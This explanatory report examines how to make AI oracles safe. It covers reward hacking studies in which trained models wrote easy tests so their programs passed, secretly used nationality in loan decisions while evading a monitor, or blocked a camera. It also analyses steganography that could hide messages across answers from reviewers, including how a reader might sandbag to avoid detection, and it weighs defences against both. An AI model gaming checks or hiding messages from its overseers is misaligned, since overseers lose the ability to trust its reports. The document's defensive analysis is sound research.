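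The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together. They compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks:

| Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote easy tests and poor programs that passed them | Wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
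| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Decisions secretly depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties from an automatic monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality.

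The camera task shows why short-sighted training works. Each block in the hole earned one point, but blocking the camera earned nothing by itself, so it was useful only to a system that counted later rewards. Systems trained with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera.

The experiments were small, with only two steps in the language-model tasks and a simple grid in the camera task. Looking only one step ahead was also not enough when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The model learned to influence the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again.

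Under MONA, a reviewer at the health office would score a plan by how useful it looked in December, without waiting for January's results. The oracle would get no reward for influencing those results, but it would still be rewarded for impressing the reviewer, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery within a single answer.

The office might also miss good ideas that no reviewer could appreciate in advance. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have trouble producing such a move. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, which they consider weak enough for developers to catch and correct most bad behaviour.

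### Discounting the future

Designers could instead make each question count for only a fraction d as much as the one before it. In the earlier example, an oracle could give up 0.2 points today, by answering less accurately, to gain 0.3 points on each of the next ten questions. It gives the accurate answer only if d is below about 0.4. When d is 0.5, the later gains are worth about 0.30 points today, which is more than the 0.2 it gives up. When d is 0.1, they are worth only about 0.03.

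A steep discount therefore prevents manipulation only when it would make the current answer less accurate. When two answers are equally accurate, any d above zero makes the oracle prefer the one that makes later questions easier. At d = 0, discounting becomes episodic reward and this preference disappears.

The 2012 work on oracle AI raised another objection, that a chain of short-term goals can serve a long-term one. Suppose d is 0.5, and every week the oracle can give up 0.02 points to raise the following week's score by 0.05. That gain is worth 0.025 today, more than the 0.02 it gives up, so the oracle makes the trade every week. After twenty weeks, the health office might have reorganised its hospitals to make them easier to predict, even if the oracle never looked more than a week ahead.

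A sharp cut-off has a related problem. Suppose that on Monday the oracle counts only Monday's and Tuesday's scores, and on Tuesday it counts only Tuesday's and Wednesday's. Monday's best answer depends on what the oracle will do on Tuesday, which depends on Wednesday's score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects of such links are hard to predict, though probably milder than those of full long-term planning.

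### Wiping the memory

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the oracle to the same starting state after each answer, so that it has no memory of earlier ones. Episodic reward lets the oracle keep its memory but removes a reason to use it for plans that span several episodes. BoMAI, for example, learns from every earlier episode but plans only for the current one.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes resets in its design for Scientist AI. Each query goes to a fresh instance, and the same query always gets the same result. According to the paper, feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query would turn it into an agent.

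Operators can easily do this by accident. An oracle with no memory of the winter plan is inconvenient, so the health office might paste the record into each new question. Even without the record, the wording of a question can reveal earlier answers, as the mention of 200 extra beds did. To follow a twenty-step plan, an oracle needs only enough information to identify the next step. That is less than five bits, which the date alone might provide.

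*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests not mentioning the AI in the query, or telling the AI to assume it is disconnected from the world. This would make it harder for the oracle to work out its own role but wouldn't hide the effects of earlier answers.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a problem even with resets and episodic reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle addresses this because it receives reward only when nobody reads its answer.

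The operators ask about some quantity F, such as January's influenza admissions, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random process occasionally triggers an erasure E. After an erasure, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real value of F, then scores the oracle's answer against it. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads its answer.

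The reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score for accuracy. Writing 𝔼 for an average over possible outcomes, the expected reward is

𝔼[I_E · S(F, o)] = P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

The oracle can't change P(E), so it does best by maximising its average score after an erasure. Suppose the score is −(F − o)², which penalises the squared error. The average squared error after an erasure is

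𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)².

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't affect F, and the variance term stays the same whatever the oracle answers. The other term is zero when

o = 𝔼[F | E].

The best answer is therefore the average value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. In the story of Nineveh, such an oracle would forecast certain destruction. The inhabitants would hear the forecast and repent, and the oracle would lose nothing when its forecast turned out wrong.

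Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies this way. After an erasure, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When people read a prediction, the profit became

0.7 × (profit after an erasure) + 0.6 × (prediction).

The network's error after erasures fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. For example, a company might earn 6 if no prediction were published, but 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. A perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would predict 6 and so underestimate this company's profit by 1.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would announce 10.5, and the announcement would cause the company to earn that much.

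Counterfactual answers are less accurate whenever people react to them. Erasures also mean that the operators must sometimes act without an answer. The automatic scoring system needs a clear result, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment works is therefore useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. The oracle could also gain by manipulating the scoring system if that system were vulnerable.

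### Erasures across a series

The answers to a series of related questions need to be erased together. Suppose the health office asks for forecasts of admissions, beds, nurses, oxygen use and postponed operations, and each answer has its own 1% chance of erasure. If only the admissions forecast is erased, planners can still infer most of it from the other four. Those four answers can also affect how many patients the hospitals admit, so the oracle could use them to make its erased admissions forecast come true.

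The oracle could learn what would happen without any of its answers only if all five were erased at once. If the erasures are independent, the probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A shared erasure removes all five answers together 1% of the time, and the oracle receives the sum of its five scores.

However, the operator then has to ask all five questions before reading any answers, so she can't base any of them on the answer to another. Later questions can also cause trouble. If she asks about nurses in December and acts on the answer, she may change the January admissions that the automatic system has yet to score.

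Armstrong and O'Rourke also forbid operators to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that people will read the second oracle's answer, it will describe a world that the second oracle has influenced.

An opposing argument uses the example of a person who will succeed unless told they will fail. The replacement oracle's score depends on what happens when nobody reads either answer, so it predicts success. The person then succeeds whether or not they read that answer, so the first oracle also predicts success, and asking again seems to do no harm.

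This works in the example because a prediction of success doesn't change the result, but in the company experiment, published predictions change profits. For the company that would earn 6, a replacement oracle would predict 6, so the first oracle would predict about 7.8. If the operators were willing to ask a third oracle after two erasures, the first would predict about 8.9. Each further replacement brings the first prediction closer to 10.5, the self-fulfilling value that the erasures were meant to avoid.

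### Comparing several oracles

Operators could also build several different oracles, prevent them from communicating and reward them for agreeing. The oracles then couldn't coordinate on a lie, but each could work out the truth alone. The truth would be what game theorists call a focal point, an option that people or machines can settle on without discussion.

Suppose two oracles are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the possible wrong answers. They would give the same wrong answer about once in 100,000 questions if each question had 1,024 possible answers, and once in 100 if the questions were yes/no. If the same faulty textbook misled both of them on 5% of questions, they would agree on a wrong answer at least 5% of the time, however many answers were possible.

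Oracles could also converge on a focal point other than the truth. If they were trained on human approval, they might all tell the operator what she hopes to hear. In the bank example, where several forecasts were honest, oracles that each maximised the accuracy score would all announce that a run was certain, without communicating.

Comparing oracles could still help against steering by selection. If one oracle gave twenty facts against the oxygen supplier and another gave a mixture, the operator would have good reason to ask how each had chosen its facts. She could also pick one of three oracles at random for each question. If only one of them was following a plan, and the plan needed it to answer four particular questions, it would answer all four in only one series out of 81, on average.

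### One correct probability for each question

An oracle based on Scientist AI would have less to choose, because its predictor only estimates probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that training must allow only one correct probability for each query, because a hidden agent could exploit any choice between equally correct answers. More computing power should bring the predictor closer to that single answer.

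In their 2026 account of the predictor, Bengio and colleagues treat most data as acts of communication, so the predictor learns that someone made a claim without assuming that the claim is true. The data then determine the correct probability of a statement. An ideal predictor would give the same forecast to an operator who wanted to close a ward and one who wanted to keep it open, unless their hopes were evidence of how many beds the hospitals needed.

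This would also make the answers in a series consistent. Suppose the predictor gives a 20% chance of a strike at the oxygen supplier. It says the supplier will fail with probability 50% if there is a strike and 5% otherwise. Its direct estimate of failure should then be

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%.

If it gave 5% when asked directly, the operator's decision would depend on how she had divided the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that Scientist AI's training penalises such inconsistencies, so a well-trained predictor should give the same probability by both routes. The paper examines whether current frontier models already do this without special training, and notes that earlier research found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability. Operators could use the same comparison to check an oracle, since at least one estimate must be wrong if the two differ.

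The guarantee of a single answer fails when a question assumes something the predictor considers impossible. A conditional probability is the probability that the assumption and the outcome are both true, divided by the probability that the assumption is true. If the assumption has zero probability, this is 0/0, and every answer fits the training objective equally well.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes asking what would happen if the AI's answer had no influence on the world. If the predictor were certain that people read every answer, this question might have no well-defined answer. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because its answers are sometimes actually erased. Scientist AI's designers suggest checking for inconsistent questions and checking the answer with a guardrail.

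Even when each statement has a single correct probability, someone or something must still choose which statements to ask about. If the health office wants ways to shorten hospital stays, for example, the options to assess have to come from somewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of an agent.

### Has a trained oracle learned the short horizon?

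Even if a model's reward doesn't depend on later questions, the trained model may still take them into account. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. If developers have also given a model a lasting character, it might pursue goals that its rewards never encouraged. Short-sighted training can also produce far-sighted behaviour even if the model isn't scheming. For example, language models trained only to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs.

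Cohen and colleagues draw a similar lesson from BoMAI. A diagram can correctly show that influencing the outside world earns no reward, but the system may still believe that it does. Its two theories about where rewards come from would produce the same behaviour until it saw a chance to tamper with the memory.

Engineers could test an oracle by offering it chances to give up accuracy now for easier questions later, as Krueger and colleagues did with their simple learners. If it never made that trade in 1,000 independent tests, they could be 95% confident that it would make it less than 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. At a rate of 0.3%, a series of twenty answers would still have about a 6% chance of including at least one that made the trade. The oracle might also behave differently outside the tests.

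These tests would miss an oracle that used only free choices, such as the order of a list, because it would give up no accuracy. Engineers could instead ask the same question many times, sometimes telling the oracle that it is the last in a series and sometimes that twenty more will follow. An oracle with a short horizon should make the same choices in both cases, apart from chance. A larger difference would be a warning sign, but finding none wouldn't rule out a longer horizon, because the oracle may not have believed what the engineers told it about the questions to come.

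## Can a message be hidden across many answers, and can it be found?

If an oracle puts a list in an unusual order, the order may be arbitrary or it may be a message. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but doesn't conceal that there is one.

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the standard problem of hidden messages in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other, so their letters must carry the plan while looking innocent to him. With an oracle, the answers are the letters and the reviewer is the warden. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, starts from Simmons's problem and calls innocent content a cover object and altered content a stego object. The hidden message is called the payload, and its length is measured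 in bits.

### Who would read the message?

A hidden message has no effect until someone decodes it, and the operator at the regional health office doesn't know any code. The oracle would have to teach her one in answers that the reviewer also reads. If a pattern were obvious enough for her to notice without being taught, the reviewer could notice it too. A susceptible person who searches the answers for hidden meanings would be an easier target, and so would an accomplice who already knew the code. If the office published its forecasts, neither would have to work there.

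Another program could also read the hidden message. For example, the office might feed the oracle's answers into scheduling software that uses a language model. The two systems would need a shared code, and similar training might give them one.

A later copy of the oracle is the most worrying reader of a hidden message, because it could use the message to undo a reset. If the operators paste the record of earlier answers into a new question, that record could contain notes that only the oracle recognises. Two copies of the same model don't need to agree on a code beforehand, since both would respond to a pattern in the same way.

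Some evidence suggests that related models have this advantage. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Ordinary GPT-4.1 models extracted more from the enciphered reasoning than GPT-5 models did. This may be because ordinary GPT-4.1 shares habits with the trained version, although the researchers suggest that stricter safeguards in the newer models could also explain it.

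### How much could 200 answers carry?

An oracle that can answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" has three options, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A probability with three figures has about 1,000 possible values and carries about 10 bits. Over 200 answers, the limits are

200 × log₂ 3 ≈ 317 bits

and

200 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 2,000 bits.

At eight bits per character, that is enough for about 40 or 250 characters of uncompressed text.

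The oracle reaches these limits only if it ignores the truth completely. If it never says anything false but sometimes withholds an answer, it has two options for each question, and 200 answers carry at most 200 bits. To reach 200 bits, it would have to say "undetermined" about half the time.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use a tighter limit from information theory. A message can't be longer than the entropy of the content that carries it, which measures how unpredictable that content is. Suppose innocent answers would be "yes" 90% of the time, "no" 5% and "undetermined" 5%. Their entropy is

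−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.57 bits.

An oracle that keeps to these frequencies can send at most 114 bits in 200 answers.

Ordinary text leaves far more room for a hidden message than short answers do. If each word of a 300-word answer had just one bit of entropy, 200 such answers could carry 60,000 bits. Keeping answers short therefore substantially reduces how much they can hide, but some messages, such as the number of the next step in a plan, need only a few bits.

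### How to measure the trace

Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how easily a warden could detect a hidden message. It compares P, the probabilities of different innocent answers, with Q, the probabilities when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

*Perfectly Secure Steganography* explains that Cachin calls a method ε-secure if the relative entropy is less than ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

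For example, suppose innocent answers are "yes" half the time, and hiding a message raises this to 55%. Then

D = 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.55) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.00725 bits.

*Information Forensics and Security* (2023) defines the measure with P and Q in this order. Anwar and colleagues swap them, which barely affects the result when P and Q differ only slightly.

For independent answers, the probability of a pair is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

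log₂ [P(x₁)P(x₂) / Q(x₁)Q(x₂)] = log₂ [P(x₁)/Q(x₁)] + log₂ [P(x₂)/Q(x₂)].

Averaging both sides shows that the relative entropies add up. In the example, 200 answers give 200 × 0.00725 = 1.45 bits. If half of all series contain a message, the best possible test would classify a series correctly this often:

| Answers in the series | Accuracy of the best test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 64% |
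| 200 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

A reviewer can do little better than guess from a single answer, but has a good chance of noticing the change when given the whole record of answers.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the distribution of answers an honest oracle would give. If she knows only that an honest oracle would say "yes" between 45% and 55% of the time, she can't treat a rate of 55% as suspicious, however long the record is. The honest rate also changes with the questions the operator asks.

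### A hundred times more answers, ten times more payload

A sender who wants to avoid detection has to change each answer less as the series grows. If the sender spreads a payload of M bits evenly over n answers, each answer carries M/n bits, and its probabilities change in proportion to that amount. Relative entropy, D, has its minimum of zero when nothing changes, so its curve is flat there and rises with the square of the change when changes are small. In the example above, halving the change from 5 percentage points to 2.5 reduces D to about a quarter of its value, from 0.00725 to 0.0018.

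For some constant c, the trace in each answer is about c(M/n)². Over the whole series it is

n × c(M/n)² = cM²/n.

If the sender will accept a total trace of at most R, then

M ≤ √(Rn/c).

At a given risk of detection, the payload grows with the square root of the number of answers. If 200 answers can carry 20 bits, 20,000 answers can carry only 200. By the same rule, asking half as many questions reduces the payload by only about 30%.

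Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* found this square-root law for messages spread over a large set of objects such as images. It also found that in many situations the sender does better by leaving some objects unused. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a message is spread evenly across all the answers, because it might be in a few heavily altered answers among many clean ones.

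*The square root law of steganographic capacity* reports tests of a version of the law for single objects, using three ways of hiding messages in digital images and four ways of detecting them. The results closely matched the prediction that capacity grows with the square root of the image's size.

The law is less certain for an oracle's answers. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking such results "with a pinch of salt" because they depend on restrictive assumptions about how the sender works. In some models, capacity grows with √n × log n, where n is the number of answers, so 20,000 answers could carry about 19 times as much as 200, rather than the ten times the law predicts. In others, capacity grows in direct proportion to n.

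### Hiding without a trace

Capacity grows in direct proportion to the number of answers when the sender knows the innocent distribution exactly. The sender can then give the altered answers the same probabilities as innocent ones, so P equals Q and the relative entropy of each answer is zero. The total is also zero for any number of answers, so no statistical test could find the message even in a million of them.

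A message can be hidden across many answers because innocent answers vary. A reviewer may know how often each answer should appear without knowing which one should appear in a given case. Someone who knows the code can therefore read a message in a series of answers that is statistically normal.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that perfect hiding is unlikely in digital media such as photographs, because neither the sender nor the detector fully knows the process that produces them. A language model, however, calculates a probability for each possible next word, so a sender who controls one can know the distribution of its ordinary text almost exactly. Anwar and colleagues point to published methods that achieve perfect security with generated text.

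Rinberg and colleagues also restate a theorem from 2002: if standard cryptography works, then for any efficient test there is a way to hide messages so that the test flags them hardly more often than innocent content. Such a method might take an impractical amount of computation, but reviewers can't count on finding a test that always works, so they have to limit the oracle's choices or look for evidence outside the text.

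### What can current models do?

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three fairly small models to hide short messages in replies to ordinary requests. Each model wrote 2,400 replies and then tried to recover the messages from them. The researchers also gave all three models the same 158 replies, which used one type of code and came almost entirely from Gemini.

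| Model | Recovered from its own 2,400 replies | Recovered from the same 158 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 (53%) | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,411 (59%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,140 (89%) | 157 |

Reading a hidden message is sometimes harder for a model than writing one. In 168 cases, a program could reconstruct the message from the reply but the model couldn't. In a set of 72 replies, Claude succeeded on 5 before the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols and on 57 afterward.

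Some successes were partly guesses. The researchers changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 replies, and Gemini still gave the original message 44 times. It had probably recognised most of a familiar phrase and filled in the rest. Guessing would work much less well for a number or a password.

The models were told to hide messages and knew the coding rules, so the experiment shows whether they can do it, not whether they would do it on their own. The percentages also count every message that arrived, even if a reviewer would have caught it.

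Anwar and colleagues describe current models' ability to hide messages as "nascent". In the 2025 studies they review, models could reason in simple codes when told to but did worse on longer or more complex text. Some models also began to disguise their wording without being told to when training penalised the plain version, so reviewers can't assume that models hide things only when instructed.

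### Rewriting answers in a standard form

Reviewers can remove some of an oracle's choices before anyone reads the answer. If the oracle lists five ways to shorten hospital stays, software can alphabetize them, which removes the nearly seven bits that their order could carry. Software can also round probabilities to the nearest 10%. This leaves 11 possible values, so 200 answers carry at most 692 bits instead of 2,000. However, rounding makes a 1% risk and a 4% risk look the same.

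Free text is harder to standardise. Anwar and colleagues tested this by adapting the loan task that Farquhar and colleagues had used for MONA. They trained a model to hide the applicant's nationality in its summaries using six codes. Nationality again determined the correct decision. Another model then reworded 1,000 summaries for each code, either lightly or thoroughly. The table shows how often the trained reader still made the right decision. Without the hidden information, it could have been right at most about 70% of the time.

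| Where the message was | Before rewriting | After light rewriting | After thorough rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Choice of words and grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Light rewriting eliminated only one of the six codes. Thorough rewriting disrupted all four that used formatting or wording. It barely affected the two that depended on which claims the summary made and how it presented the facts, because a rewriter that preserves the meaning also preserves any message hidden in it.

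Thorough rewriting also introduced errors. A language model compared the versions and flagged 16% of the thoroughly rewritten summaries, and 3% of the lightly rewritten ones, as having lost or changed important content. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. A mistake like that in a drug dose or an oxygen order could do more harm than a hidden message.

To test for hidden reasoning, Anthropic's researchers have reworded a model's written reasoning, then trained copies of an earlier model on either the original or the reworded version. If the copies perform equally well, this suggests that the model didn't depend on a code. Anwar and colleagues object that equal performance could also mean the code survived the rewriting. If the copies trained on the reworded version do worse, the rewriting may have damaged the reasoning itself.

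The six codes were artificial, and codes that arise naturally might be more fragile. Rewriting is still useful if the office stores only the rewritten answers, because a later copy of the oracle would then never see the original wording. It could still read a message in the choice of facts.

### Recomputing answers

Another defence checks that an answer came from the declared model and settings. Rinberg and colleagues designed one such check to stop someone who has taken over a company's server from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by hiding them in ordinary replies.

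A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then chooses one using random numbers. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same question, model, settings and seed should produce almost the same answer. The check has three steps:

1. The company keeps a secure log of each question, answer, seed and group of settings.
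2. A separate server with a trusted copy of the model recalculates a random sample of the answers.
3. Software compares each token with what the trusted copy would have chosen, and security staff investigate large differences.

Nobody outside the process should be able to predict the sample, because an attacker who could would put the message in the unchecked answers. An office with only 200 answers could check all of them. Checking is also much faster than writing, since the trusted copy can process a finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token.

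Honest runs still differ slightly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. An attacker who wants to pass the check can choose between tokens only at those positions. If each one allows two tokens, the attacker can send 0.02 bits per token on average, or 10 bits in an answer of 500 tokens. Over 200 answers, this still comes to 2,000 bits. Rinberg and colleagues warn that the estimate is simplified and that an attacker might find questions with more uncertain positions.

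They tested the method on four open models with 500 ordinary prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the original amount, so a theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and as 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, 200 answers of 500 tokens would produce up to 1,000 false alarms at the first rate and about ten at the second.

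Slowing a thief by a factor of 200 is valuable when he needs a trillion bytes, but much less so when he needs only a few bits. The check also can't detect a message that the declared model itself produces, because the trusted copy would produce the same message and the answer would pass. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Recomputation therefore protects the office from a tampered server or a secretly substituted model, but not from an oracle whose training led it to hide messages.

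Reviewers can protect themselves a little against the oracle by choosing its random seed. Perfect hiding requires the sender to control choices that would otherwise be random. If the reviewer supplies the random numbers, the oracle can send a message only by changing the probabilities of its outputs. The reviewer could then ask the same question with several seeds. If the oracle always listed five equally good measures in the same order, that would be worth a closer look, though the order could also reflect a harmless bias.

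### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues look for hidden messages by measuring what readers can do with them. They compare a suspected reader, which may know the code, with a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't. Both do the same task with and without the message. Each reader's gain is

I = (best score with the message) − (best score without it).

The steganographic gap is the difference between the gains,

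Δ = I_suspected − I_trusted,

and the normalised gap is

Δ / I_suspected = 1 − I_trusted / I_suspected.

A normalised gap of 0 means the message helps both readers equally, and a gap of 1 means it helps only the suspected reader. This method doesn't require knowing what innocent answers look like, and it can detect a message that leaves no statistical trace.

Suppose the reviewer at the health office suspects that the record contains a hidden message to later copies of the oracle about which of two oxygen suppliers to favour. She asks a fresh copy and a trusted model to guess which supplier the earlier copies favoured. Without the record, both are right 50% of the time. With it, the fresh copy is right 90% of the time and the trusted model 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. If she ran 100 independent trials in each condition,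 the margin of error on the gap would be about 18 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of coin flips using codewords. One model used four codewords, and its notes helped different trusted readers by different amounts:

| Trusted reader | Gain of suspected reader | Gain of trusted reader | Normalised gap |
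|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without codewords | 52 points | about 4 points | 0.92 |
| Trained with two of the four codewords | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |

The gap was about zero when the two readers were the same model. It also shrank when the trusted reader had more time to reason, because that reader worked out the code more often. A rewriter trained to reduce the gap without changing the suspected reader's answers almost closed it by making the hidden content clear to the trusted reader.

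The method also detected all six codes in the loan summaries, including the two that survived thorough rewriting. The gaps ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points, but one of the larger ones was partly an error, because the trusted reader was unused to the style of the summaries. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first restated them in its own style.

### What the gap misses

A message that anyone can read produces no gap. In another version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained a model that learned to summarise applications positively or negatively depending on nationality. An ordinary model could use the tone just as well, and both made the right decision 88% of the time. Measuring the gap therefore wouldn't expose an oracle that openly described one supplier more favourably than another.

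The reviewer also has to choose the right task. If the record secretly names a supplier and she tests whether it helps predict influenza admissions, she will find nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone could construct a message that shows a gap on a task outside the list but on none of the tasks in it. Their proof uses a message unrelated to everything on the list, so a list based on the most serious threats would still be useful.

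A test can also miss a message because it leaves out context. In another proof, the suspected reader can use the message only if it also knows a certain fact, and the gap is exactly zero when the test omits that fact. Similarly, part of a message spread across several answers may be useless without the rest. A reviewer who measured the gap for each answer separately could get zero 200 times, so she should give both readers the whole record and any other information they would have in real use.

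A positive gap doesn't prove that the answers contain a hidden message, since the trusted reader may be less capable than the suspected one. Trying several trusted readers helps rule this out. The suspected reader could also do badly on purpose to close the gap. To avoid suspicion, it would have to match the trusted reader's score, which is harder if the reviewer keeps the comparison model secret.

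The method works only if the reviewer can test the suspected reader. Testing a later copy of the oracle is easy, and testing the office's scheduling software is possible if engineers can run it without changing real appointments. Even then, the test would miss a reader that acted on the message only months later. The reviewer can't test a stranger who downloads the office's published forecasts.

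## What does reviewing the answers as a sequence catch?

Measuring the steganographic gap is one way to review the answers as a sequence, but it finds only messages that some readers can decode and others can't. A reviewer looking for steering or assembly has to run other tests on the record.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Harm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Works out what someone could build from all the released answers plus public knowledge | A dangerous plan supplied in parts |
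| Slant | Counts which way the oracle went when several answers were equally defensible | Steering by selection or wording |
| Replay | Puts the same questions to fresh copies in a different order | Steering that depends on order or memory |
| Comparison group | Compares operators who saw the answers with similar people who didn't | Any effect on decisions, whatever caused it |
| Random verification | Checks a random sample of answers thoroughly | False answers |

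### What could someone build from these answers?

A reviewer can run the assembly test with a checklist. For each harm the office worries about, an expert lists the parts needed to cause it. After every answer, the reviewer ticks any part the answer supplies, keeping the ticks from earlier answers. She also ticks any part that people could easily find elsewhere, because they don't need the oracle to get it.

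Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a program that does something similar for companies whose users might collect the parts of a fraud or a weapon over many separate sessions. After each session, a language model reads the AI's replies, but not the user's requests. It writes a 1 for each listed part that the replies contain and a 0 for each part that they don't. If the program were watching for the burglar, with columns for the holiday dates, the spare key and the alarm, three sessions might give:

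first session: 1 0 0

second session: 0 0 0

third session: 0 1 0

all sessions together: 1 1 0

The bottom row has a 1 wherever any earlier row has a 1, so harmless sessions add nothing and can't cancel earlier 1s. The program warns the company once a user holds a chosen fraction of the parts. If the threshold is two out of three, the warning comes before the burglar learns about the alarm, but the program also flags a house-sitter who knows the dates and has the key.

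The checklist covers only harms that an expert has already broken into parts. To look for others, the office could give the whole record to a specialist who had no role in the project and ask what a hostile stranger could do with the finished system. In the story of the cancer plan, reviewers read every step but missed the default password, which someone asking that question would have been more likely to find.

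### Which way do the choices lean?

The slant test uses questions that had two equally defensible answers, such as which of two equally good suppliers to recommend. Someone who hasn't seen the oracle's answers should pick these questions, because a reviewer who has seen them may pick the ones that confirm her suspicions. An even-handed oracle would favor each side about half the time.

Suppose the oracle actually favours one supplier 55% of the time. The reviewer wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an even-handed oracle and a 90% chance of catching this one. The corresponding cut-offs on the normal curve are 1.645 and 1.282, so the number of answers she needs is roughly

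n ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860.

She would raise an alarm if at least 455 of the 860 went to the favoured supplier. By then the oracle would typically have sent it 473, 43 more than an even split.

| Lean | Answers needed | Extra answers the favoured way by then |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 860 | 43 |
| 60/40 | 214 | 21 |
| 70/30 | 54 | 11 |

A slight lean takes much longer to detect, and more decisions go the favoured way before anyone notices. This trade-off is closely related to the square-root law for hidden messages. With 200 answers, the office could reliably detect only a lean of about 60/40 or stronger.

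How much the 43 answers matter depends on what the oracle gains from them. If each one decides a contract, they are worth a lot to the supplier. But if a plan needs four particular choices to all go the oracle's way, a 55/45 lean only raises the chance of that from about 6% to 9%.

A stronger slant is much easier to find. In the oxygen example, the oracle reported twenty facts in a row that counted against the supplier. Even if the supplier was going to fail, each fact had only a 6/11 chance of pointing that way. An oracle that passed on facts as it came across them would begin with five unfavourable ones less than 5% of the time. A reviewer who had planned to check after five answers could have raised the alarm when the operator's estimate of the chance of failure was still 12%, long before it passed 50%. She would need some idea of the facts the oracle had left out, because an oracle that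 hid nothing would give the same answers about a supplier with nothing in its favour.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is enough

The reviewer can test the answers before she has 860 of them. But if she applied an ordinary 5% test after every answer and stopped at the first alarm, she would eventually accuse almost every even-handed oracle, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

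During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows for repeated looks, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The reviewer keeps a running ratio that shows how much better a 55/45 lean explains the choices so far than an even split does. It starts at 1. Each choice for the favoured supplier multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each choice for the other multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. For roughly the same error rates as before, she stops in one of two cases:

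- if the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18, she concludes that the oracle leans;
- if it falls to 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105, she concludes that it doesn't.

On average this takes about 470 answers if the oracle does favour one supplier, and that supplier would by then have about 24 extra answers instead of 43. It takes about 400 if the oracle is even-handed. An unlucky series could run past 860.

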